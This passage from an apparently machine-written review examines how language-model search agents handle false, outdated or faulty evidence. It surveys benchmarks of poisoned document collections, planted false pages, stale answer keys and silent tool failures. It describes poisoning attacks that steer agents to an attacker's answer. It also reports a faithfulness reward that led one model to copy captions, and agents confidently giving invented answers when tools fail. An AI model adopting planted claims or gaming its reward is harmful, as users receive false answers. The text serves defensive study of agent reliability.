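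*Context-DPO* (2024) introduced a set of such questions, called ConFiQA, and a way to train on them with direct preference optimization, which makes a model more likely to give the preferred answer in a pair and less likely to give the rejected one. Here the preferred answer is the one that follows the altered passage. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (2025) presents CANOE, which uses reinforcement learning for the same purpose. It generates short questions whose answers a program can check, and rewards the model according to fixed rules.

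*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) compared these methods with a new one, ProbeRAG. The table shows how often two models' answers exactly matched the altered passage's answer on the part of ConFiQA where each passage contains several false facts.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None of these methods | 22.5% | 50.2% |
| Context-DPO | 67.7% | 50.1% |
| CANOE | 74.2% | 81.7% |
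| ProbeRAG | 87.7% | 89.7% |

Context-DPO tripled the rate in Llama but had no effect on Qwen, while the other two methods raised it in both. Training can evidently make a language model much more likely to repeat false text, at least when the training is designed to do that.

ProbeRAG uses a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activity, to detect statements that conflict with the model's existing knowledge. It marks those statements and trains the model to give them more attention. A developer worried about false pages could instead use the same probe as a warning.

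Tests can also reward a model for following a false passage. FaithEval, a benchmark of faithfulness to supplied text, includes counterfactual passages along with unanswerable and inconsistent ones. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Popovic and colleagues, 2025), a safety-testing platform, tests for hallucination with FaithEval's 4,992 questions and TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. A model that corrects false statements can gain on TruthfulQA and lose on FaithEval, and the platform averages the two into a single hallucination score.

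### Whether models still ignore what they read

Researchers use false passages because a right answer based on a true passage could also have come from the model's memory. Changing a fact in the passage shows which source the model used. Following the passage over memory is also useful in practice, because a model trained last year has to give the library's new hours if they changed last week.

Models sometimes reject ordinary information. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025) gives the example of a text stating that Li Wei lives in Russia and Sergey lives in China. When asked who lives in Russia, Mistral-7B replied that Li Wei does not, because the name is Chinese. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports that alignment training, which is meant to make models helpful and safe, can cause them to override a document without saying so. Much stronger models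 can also neglect their sources. In the question-answering contest described in *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026), GPT-5.5 generally led the official scores, but its citation faithfulness was only 0.417. When the documents were noisy, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 answered mostly from what they had learned in training.

But models also follow text that they should reject. In *MisleadQA* (2026), models given only a false passage repeated the passage's answer about three-quarters of the time. *When Context Misleads* (2026) tested whether models would stick to facts about the world when the supplied material, mostly worked examples, pointed to a false answer. The top-ranked model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave the true answer only 49.6% of the time and the misleading one 40.4%. In the Qwen3 family, larger models were better at learning from examples but worse at resisting misleading ones. *Context-DPO*, by contrast,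 had reported that larger models tended to follow altered passages less, though it called for more experiments. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since a passage with a changed fact and a set of misleading examples are different kinds of evidence.

The premise that models ignore new information is therefore only partly true, and it doesn't justify training them to believe everything they read. In counterfactual training data, the answer key always agrees with the passage even though the passage is false, so *q* in the incentive model is 1. A model can score perfectly on such data without learning when to doubt a passage. It also can't learn to tell a changed fact from an invented one, because the correct response to both is to follow the text. *Context-DPO* also acknowledges that its method had not been tested extensively in typical real-world retrieval.

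*FAITH* (2026) describes training a model to bring another model's answers into line with retrieved passages. This often corrected mistakes, but in one example the passages were misleading and the trained model changed a right answer to a wrong one.

*To Trust or Not to Trust?* (2024) proposes a measure that tests for both failures. "Situated faithfulness" is the average of a model's accuracy with true passages and its accuracy with false ones:

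situated faithfulness = (accuracy with true text + accuracy with false text) / 2

A model that always follows its text gets 100% on the first part and 0% on the second, for a score of 50%. The same model would score 100% on a counterfactual test. If a model can answer 60% of the questions from memory, its best possible score is 80%, because a false passage can't supply the answers it doesn't know. A search agent could do better, since it can look for another source.

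It is less clear whether training can improve one part without harming the other. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) concludes that models' deference to users' false claims is closely connected to their useful ability to revise an answer when new information arrives, so reducing the deference may weaken that ability. More encouragingly, *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) trained models on paired attempts with and without retrieved text to teach them when to rely on their own knowledge. The method beat earlier ones by 22.89% on counterfactual passages, with no loss when the passages were fully accurate. This suggests that the trade-off is avoidable, at least on questions a model can already answer.

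### A faithfulness reward that led to copying

The closest experimental evidence on how a faithfulness reward affects trust comes from models that answer questions about images. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (Zhao, Shah and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train one such model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The questions were mostly about counting objects and judging their positions.

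In some runs, the researchers added text to 40% of the training questions, split equally among correct captions, wrong captions, correct starts to the reasoning and wrong starts. They included correct text so that the model couldn't succeed by distrusting all of it. When the reward was mainly for right answers, this training brought accuracy on questions with wrong captions close to accuracy on unaltered questions. The model often began by writing its own description of the image, which helped it avoid the caption's mistake. However, its reasoning became less consistent with its answers as training went on.

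To correct this, the researchers rewarded a right answer only if a judge model found that the reasoning agreed with it. When the model was trained without the extra text, this kept its answers and reasoning consistent, but it relied too much on misleading text when tested. Combining the reward with the extra text made training unstable, and the model often ended up copying whatever text it was given. In one example, the image shows carrot sticks between a bowl of hummus and some chocolates, but the caption calls them celery sticks. The model trained without the consistency condition answered "carrot sticks" based on the image, while the model trained with it repeated "celery sticks" from the caption.

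Zhao and colleagues suggest that correct captions were responsible. Copying a correct caption gives a right answer and reasoning that matches it, so it earns full reward with little effort. This could outweigh the reward lost by copying wrong captions. Suppose, for illustration, that half the captions are correct, so copying earns 0.5 on average. Suppose also that a model that examines the image is right 80% of the time, but the judge finds its longer reasoning consistent only 60% of the time. If the two are independent, examining the image earns 0.48 on average, slightly less than copying. If only right answers were rewarded, examining the image would earn 0.8 and copying would still earn 0.5.

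The result doesn't transfer directly to search agents, because "faithfulness" here means that the answer matches the model's own reasoning, while a validity reward compares the reasoning with a source. The researchers also call these runs early attempts, and in their other experiments, runs that differed only in their random starting point gave very different results. Still, their reward did not require the model to treat the captions as true, and the model learned to copy them.

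### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have measured directly whether validity rewards make search agents more credulous. The claim is inferred from the incentive model, the image experiment and the success of counterfactual training, each of which is incomplete evidence. The model depends on a value of *j* that nobody has reported for a working judge, and counterfactual training is designed to produce the behaviour in question. Chen and colleagues found that their faithfulness-trained medical agent lost more accuracy when they replaced its search results, but the replacements were irrelevant rather than false, and an agent that depends heavily on its evidence could still reject a page that looks wrong.

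A direct test would train two copies of the same agent, one with a validity reward and one without, and compare how often each adopts the claims on planted false pages. The training material would also need some false pages, since on clean material both agents would learn to trust what they read. Researchers could also vary the judge and the weight of the validity reward. If the incentive model is right, a small weight and a lenient judge should make little difference under an algorithm like PPO, while a large weight and a judge that penalizes contradiction should make the agent noticeably easier to fool.

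## False and outdated documents

A false or outdated web page can mislead even an agent that reasons well. Researchers have tested agents with both kinds of page, using general-purpose models rather than models trained with a validity reward. The tests therefore measure how much current agents trust what they find.

### Poisoned document collections

Researchers first studied false documents as an attack on retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, in which a program fetches passages from a document collection and a model answers from them. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), the attack added five false texts for each target question to a collection of millions, and the model gave the attacker's chosen answer 90% of the time. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that such attacks work only when the program retrieves more false texts than texts with the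 correct answer.

That condition suggests a search agent should be fairly safe from a single false page, because it can keep searching, and every true page it finds makes the false one more of an outlier. Later experiments with agents tested this directly.

### A benchmark with one false page

*DRNoise* (2026) presents a benchmark of 100 research tasks. For each task, the researchers wrote two chains of records that lead to the same answer. No single record contains the answer, so an agent has to combine several. The agent attempts each task under two conditions. In the clean condition, it can search the true records and a large background collection. In the noisy condition, it can also find one ordinary-looking page that directly states a wrong answer. The question, the true records and the search tool are the same in both conditions.

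One task asks for the supplier whose safety certification was still current on 31 March 2024 and whose three shipments that month all arrived on time. Either of two chains of records leads to Brindle Components. The first includes a vendor directory, which matches the code V-73 to Brindle Components and V-18 to Orison Fabrication, and records that list when certifications expire, which shipments belong to which vendor, and when each shipment was due and arrived. The second runs through payment accounts and gate records. The added page, a short review in a trade publication, names Orison Fabrication as the supplier that met both conditions.

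A judge that checks only whether an answer follows from a retrieved page could pass "Orison Fabrication", because the review supports it in a single step. To support "Brindle Components", the agent has to match codes to names, compare several times and dates, rule out the other suppliers, and make sure it has seen every March shipment, since a fourth one might have been late.

The 100 tasks are split evenly among ten kinds, which include finding the latest qualifying date, ranking candidates and adding up costs. In total, they have 1,650 true records and 100 false pages. Each search returns extracts from five documents, and the agent has up to 100 rounds. The table shows averages over three runs. Its last column gives the share of tasks solved in the clean condition for which the model switched to the planted answer in the noisy condition. The researchers call this share conditional deference.

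| Model | Accuracy without the false page | Accuracy with it | Solved tasks that switched to the planted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

In a large collection, a single page with a planted answer reduced the share of tasks that the four strong models solved by 66 to 88 percentage points. Qwen3-32B lost only 7 points, but it had solved very few tasks to begin with. Performance on the clean tasks didn't determine how well a model resisted the planted answer. MiMo and GPT-5.4 solved almost the same share of clean tasks, but MiMo switched to the planted answer far more often.

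Yes-or-no questions could inflate the last column, because any wrong answer to them is also the planted one, but they don't explain the result. In one GPT-5.4 run that the researchers analysed closely, the model switched its answer on at least 62 of the 71 solved tasks that weren't yes-or-no questions. The problem also occurred with a different agent program, MiroFlow, where GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 70% to 22%.

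In the benchmark's noisy condition, every task has a convenient page with a wrong answer, so an agent can never gain by trusting it. The benchmark measures whether agents check such a page when they can, and they mostly didn't. These figures don't estimate how often agents err on the open web, where trusting a trade review is often reasonable and an agent that joins a dozen records has many chances to make a mistake.

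### Stopping too early and ignoring a refutation

According to its search records, GPT-5.4 often stopped searching too early, and it also gave the planted answer in tasks where it had retrieved true records. With the false page available, its average number of searches fell from 7.1 to 4.5, and the share of tasks in which it retrieved a complete chain of records fell from 45% to 16%. In all 100 noisy tasks, it retrieved at least one true record along with the false page. But it retrieved a complete chain in only 10 of the 68 tasks where it switched from the right answer to the planted one.

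In a task about a code name, for example, GPT-5.4 searched twice and got the same five documents both times. The four true records didn't connect the experiment in the question to any name, so they were consistent with both the right answer, Blue Heron, and the planted answer, Silver Larch. The model answered "Silver Larch". Without the false page, it had searched four times and answered correctly.

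At other times, GPT-5.4 found evidence that refuted the planted answer but didn't use it. Another supplier task was about certifications and deliveries in April. By the seventh search, the agent had records showing that Palisade Coatings met both conditions and that a shipment from Rook Machining, due at 11:30, had arrived at 12:06. The ninth search returned the late delivery record again, but GPT-5.4 still gave the planted answer, "Rook Machining". In the clean condition, it had reached the right answer after only five searches. The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't indicate how common each failure is.

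*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) tested agents with wrong hints instead of false pages and found a similar mixture. An agent running Qwen3.5 answered with the hinted candidate ten times. Its searches had returned the page with the correct evidence in eight of those cases, but it opened the page in only three. An agent running Nemotron adopted the hint 21 times and never retrieved that page.

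### What reduced the effect

*DRNoise* changes one part of the set-up at a time to see what would help GPT-5.4. These comparisons use a single run, in which the unmodified agent solved 81 tasks without the false page and 12 with it.

| Change to the noisy condition | Correct out of 100 | Solved tasks that switched |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 84.0% |
| General instruction to verify | 28 | 69.1% |
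| Instruction to check summaries against records | 67 | 19.8% |
| Instruction to cite two independent records | 64 | 21.0% |
| False claim in a hedged, anonymous forum post | 35 | 54.3% |
| False claim in an official audit report | 12 | 82.7% |
| One chain replaced by a page stating the true answer | 63 | 35.8% |
| All true records supplied at once | 91 | 8.0% |

The general instruction was for the model to make sure that the retrieved documents supported its answer, and to keep searching for confirmation. The trade review does support "Orison Fabrication", so an agent can fully follow the first half of the instruction and still give the planted answer.

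The two specific instructions worked much better. They warned the model that a high-level summary might state an answer directly, and told it to prefer the underlying records if the two conflicted. But they also revealed where the falsehood was. The researchers present them as a way to find out what the model can do, not as a fair test of a defence. A rule that favours records over summaries would also fail against a forged delivery record.

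The claim misled the model less when it came from a forum post than when it came from the trade review, but the post was also worded more tentatively, which may explain part of the difference. An official audit report was no more persuasive than the review, so a source that looked ordinary was apparently enough to mislead the model.

Adding one page that directly states the true answer raised accuracy from 12% to 63%, which helps to reconcile these results with the earlier work on poisoned collections. True records outnumber the false page in every task, but none of them states the answer. The count that matters in *Practical Poisoning Attacks* is of pages that state an answer, and the false page led that count one to zero until the added page evened it.

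When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 all the true records at once instead of having it search, it solved all 100 tasks without the false page and 91 with it. In the search condition, it had switched to the planted answer on 68 tasks. Because it got only 9 wrong when given the true records along with the false page, it must have answered at least 59 of those 68 correctly. GPT-5.4 could usually resolve the conflict when it had the evidence, but as a search agent it seldom gathered the material or compared it.

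Replacing the search engine didn't help. With BM25, which matches keywords, GPT-5.4 solved only 23 tasks in the clean condition, and it gave the planted answer to all 23 in the noisy condition.

### Why unlimited searching may not be enough

The researchers also derived a mathematical limit on how much extra searching can protect an agent. Their model begins when the agent has seen the false page but found nothing that refutes it. Refuting the page takes *m* stages. In the supplier task, these might be finding Orison's vendor code, then its list of shipments, then a late arrival. Before each search, the agent stops and answers with probability *s*. If it continues, the search completes a stage with probability *p*.

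So on each round the agent stops with probability *s*, advances with probability (1 − *s*)*p*, or else stays where it is and tries again. With no limit on searches, the failed tries drop out of the calculation, and the chance of completing a stage before stopping is

(1 − *s*)*p* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*p*)

The agent has to do this *m* times in a row. In the worst case, it gives the planted answer whenever it stops early. If it never gives that answer once it has a refutation, then

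worst-case risk = 1 − [(1 − *s*)*p* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*p*)]ᵐ

Suppose the agent stops with probability 0.1, a search makes progress with probability 0.5, and the refutation takes three stages. Then (1 − 0.1) × 0.5 is 0.45, and the chance of completing one stage is 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. The chance of completing all three is about 0.55, which leaves a risk of about 0.45. The full version of the formula, which includes a limit on searches, gives these figures for the same agent:

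| Searches allowed | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.47 |
| Unlimited | 0.45 |

Allowing more than about ten searches barely lowers the risk, because an agent that has already answered can't use the extra ones. Lowering the agent's stopping probability to 0.02 helps more, reducing the risk with unlimited searches to 0.11. Better searches help less in this example, because raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.9 with the original stopping probability lowers the risk only to 0.29.

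The formula can also include cases where the agent finds a refutation but still gives the planted answer. If this happens in 20% of the cases where it finds one, the worst case in the example rises from 0.45 to 0.56.

All of these numbers are upper bounds, because an agent that stops early might decline to answer or guess correctly. The researchers also did not measure *s* or *p* for any real model, so the result is more useful as a warning about testing than as an estimate. An agent could score 100% on clean tasks and always make good use of a refutation, yet still often give the planted answer because it tends to stop when it reads a direct statement.

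Developers could try to train this habit away. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) describes a reward that penalizes answering before the evidence is sufficient much more than taking an unnecessary extra step. In one example, answering too soon scores −7.42, while an extra step only slightly lowers the score through a time discount. Whether this would help against a false page depends on what counts as sufficient evidence. If the trade review alone appears to settle the question, the reward doesn't penalize the agent for stopping there.

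### False pages in longer research

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, found the same weakness in agents that write long reports. They ran 100 research tasks on two open-source agent programs, each with three models. No report adopted the false conclusion the researchers had prepared for its task when there were no false documents, but 54.7% did when there was one. Further copies raised the rate only slightly, to a peak of 61.0% with three documents.

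Timing mattered much more. Agents adopted the false claim in 40.5% of reports when the document arrived before the research began, and in 85.5% when it arrived just before the final writing. Early exposure leaves time for later findings to displace the claim, which fits the idea that stopping too soon is part of the problem.

The agents repeated conclusions from documents that their own models could identify as misleading when that was their only task. Before using a false document, Zhu and colleagues had five models with search tools check it, and kept it only if all five classed it as misleading. Those five included the three models that ran the agents. Checking the finished report did not reliably solve the problem. For one agent program, adoption was between 60% and 76% with no defence, and between 20% and 58%, depending on the model, when a second agent with the same model checked the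 report claim by claim. The second agent searched the same contaminated collection, so it could find the false document again.

Commercial systems are vulnerable too. Google's Gemini Deep Research adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports after one false document and 54% after three, but it adopted only 8% of conclusions attributed to obscure institutions.

In two experiments with simulated webs, a single false document was often enough to mislead AI agents. In *The Synthetic Web* (2026), the accuracy of six frontier models collapsed when one convincing false article was placed at the top of the search results. The models hardly searched more than usual, although they had unrestricted access to true articles. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) varied the number of fabricated documents among ten search results. Agents accepted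 the false claim 88.1% of the time when one result was fabricated and at least 98% of the time when five or more were.

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested models that *DRNoise* didn't. It altered the search results themselves, and Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each adopted a plausible wrong value about half the time. This is a harsher test than adding one page, because it also removes the correct value from the results. Newer, stronger models may do better.

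### When a true page goes out of date

An outdated page misleads by a different route from the trade review, because its author made no mistake. Suppose the library closed at six on Saturdays until 2024 and has closed at four ever since. An agent finds a page from March 2023 and reasons as follows:

- In March 2023, the library closed at six on Saturdays.
- Today is Saturday.
- The library's Saturday hours have not changed since March 2023.
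- So the library closes at six today.

The agent would normally leave out the third line. The argument is then invalid, because the hours in 2023 don't determine the hours today. Adding the line makes the argument valid but unsound. A strict judge could therefore fail the step for skipping a premise, while a lenient judge would supply the premise and pass it. Neither could test the premise against the page, since a page from March 2023 contains nothing about what happened later.

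Dates can help, but an agent has to distinguish three of them. The event date is when a fact began or stopped being true, and the old hours stopped being true in 2024. The publication date is when someone posted the text, and the retrieval date is when the agent fetched it. If a local news site reposts an old visitor guide in 2026 and an agent fetches it soon after, the publication and retrieval dates are both recent, even though the hours in the guide ended two years earlier.

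Preferring the newest page can also produce wrong answers, because some questions are about the past. *VersionRAG* (2025) gives the example of a programmer who asks how stable a certain function is in version 15.14.0 of Node.js, a tool for running JavaScript programs. The newer documentation, for version 16.20.2, marks the function as deprecated, meaning that programmers should stop using it, but that is the wrong answer for version 15.14.0. According to *TimelyRAG* (2026), successive versions of a regulation can be nearly identical except for a clause about scope, an effective date or a period of validity, so a search engine that matches on meaning can't determine which one applies.

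### How models handle outdated documents

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 real reversals in medicine, law, software and online platform policies. One is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule *Chevron*, which for four decades had required courts to defer to federal agencies. For each reversal, the researchers prepared one document supporting the current answer and one supporting the old answer. They counted a model as "poisoned" only if it answered correctly without any document but incorrectly after reading the outdated one.

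The outdated document overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's when the prompt only presented it. When the prompt told the models to follow the document in any conflict, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. That instruction resembles what a strong validity reward would teach, though here the models were prompted, not trained, to follow it. Greater knowledge did not protect GPT-5.5, which answered at least 92% of the questions correctly on its own. One outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers.

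Models used current documents well, following them in 97% to 100% of trials, but they were poor at noticing when a document was outdated.

To test whether dates help, the researchers took 50 reversals with a known changeover and showed models the same old document twice. One prompt set the current date before the changeover, when the document was still right, and the other set it afterwards. The correct answer flips between the two prompts, but the models' answers changed only modestly. After the researchers added an explicit statement of when the old advice stopped applying, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model switched correctly in all 50 cases. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model switched in 47 when the statement was a sentence and in all 50 when it was a small table.

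The large models can evidently apply an expiry date when they have one. In the library example, "these hours apply until May 2024" would probably be enough, but "published March 2023" would help little. Most web pages give only a publication date, or no date at all. Ahmed and colleagues also tried ranking search results partly by recency, which reduced poisoning by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points when the dates were accurate. When the dates were wrong, the ranking could favour the outdated document.

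### Old pages mixed with new ones

An agent on the open web will often find old and new pages together. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 144 questions about changing facts. With web search, the best of 13 models, GPT-5.4, answered 70.1% correctly. The researchers found that distraction was the most common cause of failure in the two leading models. In these cases, the model had retrieved the evidence it needed and could answer correctly from that evidence alone, but it went wrong when it also saw the conflicting pages.

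They then gave three models fixed sets of documents. Every set included the correct evidence, and they varied the other documents. "Near-miss" pages answer a slightly different question, such as one about the United States when the original question is about the world. Republished pages are old pages with a new date, and fabricated pages are copies of the correct evidence with names changed.

| Documents added to the correct evidence | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.8-27B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
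|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 70.1% | 64.2% |
| Outdated pages | 64.6% | 63.9% | 56.8% |
| Outdated and near-miss pages | 55.6% | 61.8% | 51.4% |
| The same, plus republished and fabricated pages | 43.1% | 43.1% | 34.8% |
| The same, with web addresses hidden | 34.0% | 34.7% | 28.6% |

Outdated pages alone lowered scores by only 6 or 7 points, far less than in the study of reversals, probably because the models here also had a current page to compare them with. If so, an old page does harm mainly when the agent finds nothing newer, so stopping the search early is as risky with outdated evidence as with false evidence.

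The small loss may also make the models look more reliable than they are. Hu and colleagues found that in earlier benchmarks of this kind, nearly all the misleading documents were older than the correct one, so a model could succeed just by picking the latest date. That shortcut fails when an old page is republished with a new date. The models they tested relied heavily on dates and website names, which anyone can change. When the researchers swapped the dates of outdated and correct documents without changing the text, accuracy fell by 7.3 points. Swapping the website names of adversarial and correct documents lowered it by 23.6 points.

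Asking a model to judge each document before answering had mixed results. When false pages were present and addresses were visible, it raised GPT-5.4-mini's score from 43.1% to 57.6% and Qwen's from 43.1% to 59.0%, but lowered GLM's from 34.8% to 19.8%. The false pages in this test are artificial, and the researchers can't rule out that some made the right answer impossible to determine, though two annotators who checked 30 questions found no such case.

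### Answer keys also age

A program usually assigns an outcome reward by comparing the agent's answer with a stored key. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, gives the example of a search agent whose final answer either contains the correct fact or doesn't. Comparing the answer with the key doesn't show whether the key is still correct, so the reward may not correct an agent that trusts old pages.

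Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, took the questions in five popular question sets whose answers can change over time, and compared the answer keys with answers from the web in July 2025. Between 24% and 64% of those keys were out of date, depending on the set. One set, released in 2023, still gave China as the most populous country, although India had overtaken it, so a model that correctly answers "India" is marked wrong. Across eight models, current answers were marked wrong on about 8% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions, depending on the model. The web answers came from an automated search that annotators judged about 90% accurate, so some of the apparent ageing is probably error in the comparison.

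Models agreed more with outdated answer keys when they were given an old passage. BoolQ, one of the five sets, includes a supporting passage with each question. Without the passage, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers matched current facts 2.7 percentage points more often than they matched the key. With the passage, they matched the key 12.2 points more often than they matched current facts. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the passages anchor models to obsolete answers.

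Natural Questions, which Xu and colleagues used to train VERITAS, was the least outdated of the five, at 24%. The mismatch was probably small in their training because the agent searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia that was about as old as the answer key. It would become a problem if a developer kept the old questions and connected the agent to the live web. The VERITAS formula would then give a reward of 1.07 to an agent that faithfully followed an old page to an old answer, but 0.07 to one that found the new page and followed it just as faithfully.

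Suppose that three of eight attempts find the library's new hours, five rely on the old page, and the answer key still has the old hours. With GRPO and an exact-match reward, the three correct attempts each get an advantage of about −1.29, and the five outdated ones each get about +0.77. Training would make the agent less likely to look for the newer page. Adding a validity reward couldn't correct this, because both groups reason well from what they read.

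Even benchmarks designed around changing facts have outdated answer keys. Hu and colleagues checked the keys behind apparent failures and found that 86% of the mistakes in those keys were due to changes in the world or in the supporting pages. Errors also spread because developers reuse one another's data. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) report that benchmark labels rarely change after release, and that wrong labels pass into later benchmarks and reward-model training data.

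Developers can recheck their answer keys regularly, but it may be less work to put a date in the question. "When did the library close on Saturdays in March 2023?" has the same answer every year. The agent also has to work out which page applied at the time, a step that models in the study of reversals usually missed unless someone gave them the expiry date.

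## Wrong results from tools

An agent usually has better reason to trust a calculator or a database than a web page, because such tools do one job and mostly do it correctly. But when they fail, their wrong results often have the same format as right ones. Suppose an agent uses a library's catalogue to count its large-print novels. The library has 9,000 novels, 600 of them in large print, but the catalogue's instructions give the wrong name for the large-print filter. The agent follows them, and the catalogue ignores the unknown filter and returns 9,000. The step "the library holds 9,000 large-print novels" follows from that result, so a validity reward would give it full credit.

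### Errors that look like successes

In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent requests with plausible mistakes to 15 public research databases and similar services. Eleven of them responded to at least one mistake with a wrong or incomplete result marked as a success. Ten ignored a misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count, which was up to 691 times too large.

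The researchers then gave agents a test catalogue with faults of this kind. Three versions of GPT-5.6 reported a wrong count in 59% to 89% of the faulty runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did best when the catalogue worked, had the highest rate of wrong counts. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), agents confidently gave invented answers in 6% to 26% of runs with a faulty tool, typically because they had accepted the bad data when they first saw it. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a case where a tool returned a spatially impossible result and none of eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, challenged it.

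Models seem to trust a computed result more when it comes from a tool. Yang and colleagues gave six models wrong answers to arithmetic problems. The models adopted 40.2% of the wrong numbers that came from a code-execution tool, but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same output and 3.8% when it appeared under a heading as background. The conditions also differed in whether the models had a tool to call, which may explain part of the gap. There was no such gap for search results, which the models adopted at least 75% of the time regardless of how they received them.

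A model can notice a problem with a tool's result and still adopt it. Yang and colleagues read the reasoning of two Qwen models in runs where they gave a wrong result from the code tool as their answer. The models mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of these runs, and wrote down the correct value in 73% and 64%.

### When a faulty tool is worse than none

In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent with a bad tool would do better with no evidence. They kept the instructions, available actions and eight-step limit the same, and changed only whether the tool returned correct evidence, misleading evidence or none. The misleading search results were paragraphs about something other than what the agent had looked up. The misleading calculator results were about 10% off, and repeating a calculation gave the same wrong number.

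The table shows the main results. HotpotQA scores are F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100. The other scores are percentages of correct answers. The task in FEVER is to decide whether evidence supports a claim, and GSM8K is the set of grade-school word problems.

| Task and model | Correct evidence | No evidence | Misleading evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
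| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| FEVER, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| GSM8K with calculator, Qwen2.5-7B | 83 | 52 | 14 |

In every row, misleading evidence was worse than none. A better search engine didn't change this. When the researchers made the tool return exactly the pages needed, Qwen's score with correct evidence rose to 54.9, but its other two scores hardly changed.

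The search test probably overstates how much the agents believed what they read. GPT-4o used an average of 7.8 of its eight steps when the evidence was misleading, so it may often have run out of steps while looking for something useful. An accuracy of 11% on FEVER, where a claim has only a few possible labels, is also lower than guessing would give. The calculator test comes closer to testing trust, since a number that is 10% off looks like an answer, but it was a small pilot of 100 problems.

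More plausible evidence was still harmful. When Qwen's searches returned only pages on related topics that lacked the answer, it scored 9.5 on HotpotQA, less than half its score with no evidence. The damage was worst when the tool kept failing. When only the first search was misleading and later ones worked normally, Qwen recovered to 39.1.

These scores also show how often a tool can fail before it stops being worth having. Suppose a tool misleads the agent throughout a fraction *p* of its tasks and works properly on the rest. The agent is better off with the tool as long as

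*p* < (score with correct evidence − score with none) / (score with correct evidence − score with misleading evidence)

For Qwen on HotpotQA, this is 22.5/40.1, or about 56%. It is 45% for the calculator and 21% for GPT-4o on HotpotQA. GPT-4o can tolerate fewer failures because it can answer many of the questions without help, so it has more correct answers to lose. A calculator that fails on 1% of tasks is still well worth using in all of these cases.

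All of these models are old by late 2026, and most are very small, but bad evidence can still mislead newer models. When Yang and colleagues corrupted the search results given to GPT-5.4 and three other recent models, the models switched to the wrong value on 33% to 40% of the questions they had answered correctly without searching.

### Why doubt alone doesn't help much

Zhang and colleagues told agents that their tools might be wrong, then tested them on HotpotQA with 30%, 50% or 70% of the search results corrupted. The warning raised scores by only 1.4 to 5.7 points. Qwen was more likely to fail when its reasoning after the first search was longer and more hedged. The agent could express uncertainty and still follow the evidence its search returned.

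In *ToolGate*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit in a model that uses tools such as object detectors to answer questions about images. They showed it images of plainly visible objects, along with a false report that a detector had found nothing. The model assigned a probability of 0.99 to the object being visible when the report was correct, but only 0.14 when it was false. Instructing the model to distrust tools that contradict the image raised this only to 0.46.

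They also estimated how often this happens with real tool errors. In 309 cases, a tool was wrong and the model had the right answer before the call. The model usually kept its answer, but the wrong result overturned it in 43 cases, or 14%. The estimate is rough because a language model judged which tool results were wrong, and two rounds of judging disagreed on 35% of the cases.

Training may not help much either. Yang and colleagues used GRPO to train three models, rewarding right answers whether the search results were correct or corrupted. After training, one model adopted the corrupted values less often, by 2.5 percentage points, but the other two adopted them more often, by 2.5 and 0.9 points.

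Zhang and colleagues also tried a check outside the model. For each query, the program around the agent fetched two results independently and passed one on only if the two were similar enough. Otherwise it reported that there were no results. The check never let a corrupted result through, but it had little effect on Qwen's final answers and made Llama's worse.

| Share of results corrupted | Change in Qwen2.5-7B's F1 | Change in Llama-3.1-8B's F1 |
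|---|---|---|
| 30% | +0.5 | −1.7 |
| 50% | +3.6 | −3.3 |
| 70% | +5.9 | −4.8 |

Part of the explanation is that the check also discarded a good result whenever the result it was paired with was bad. With 30% corruption, the chance that two independent results are both good is 0.7², or 49%, and the check accepted 527 of 1,043.

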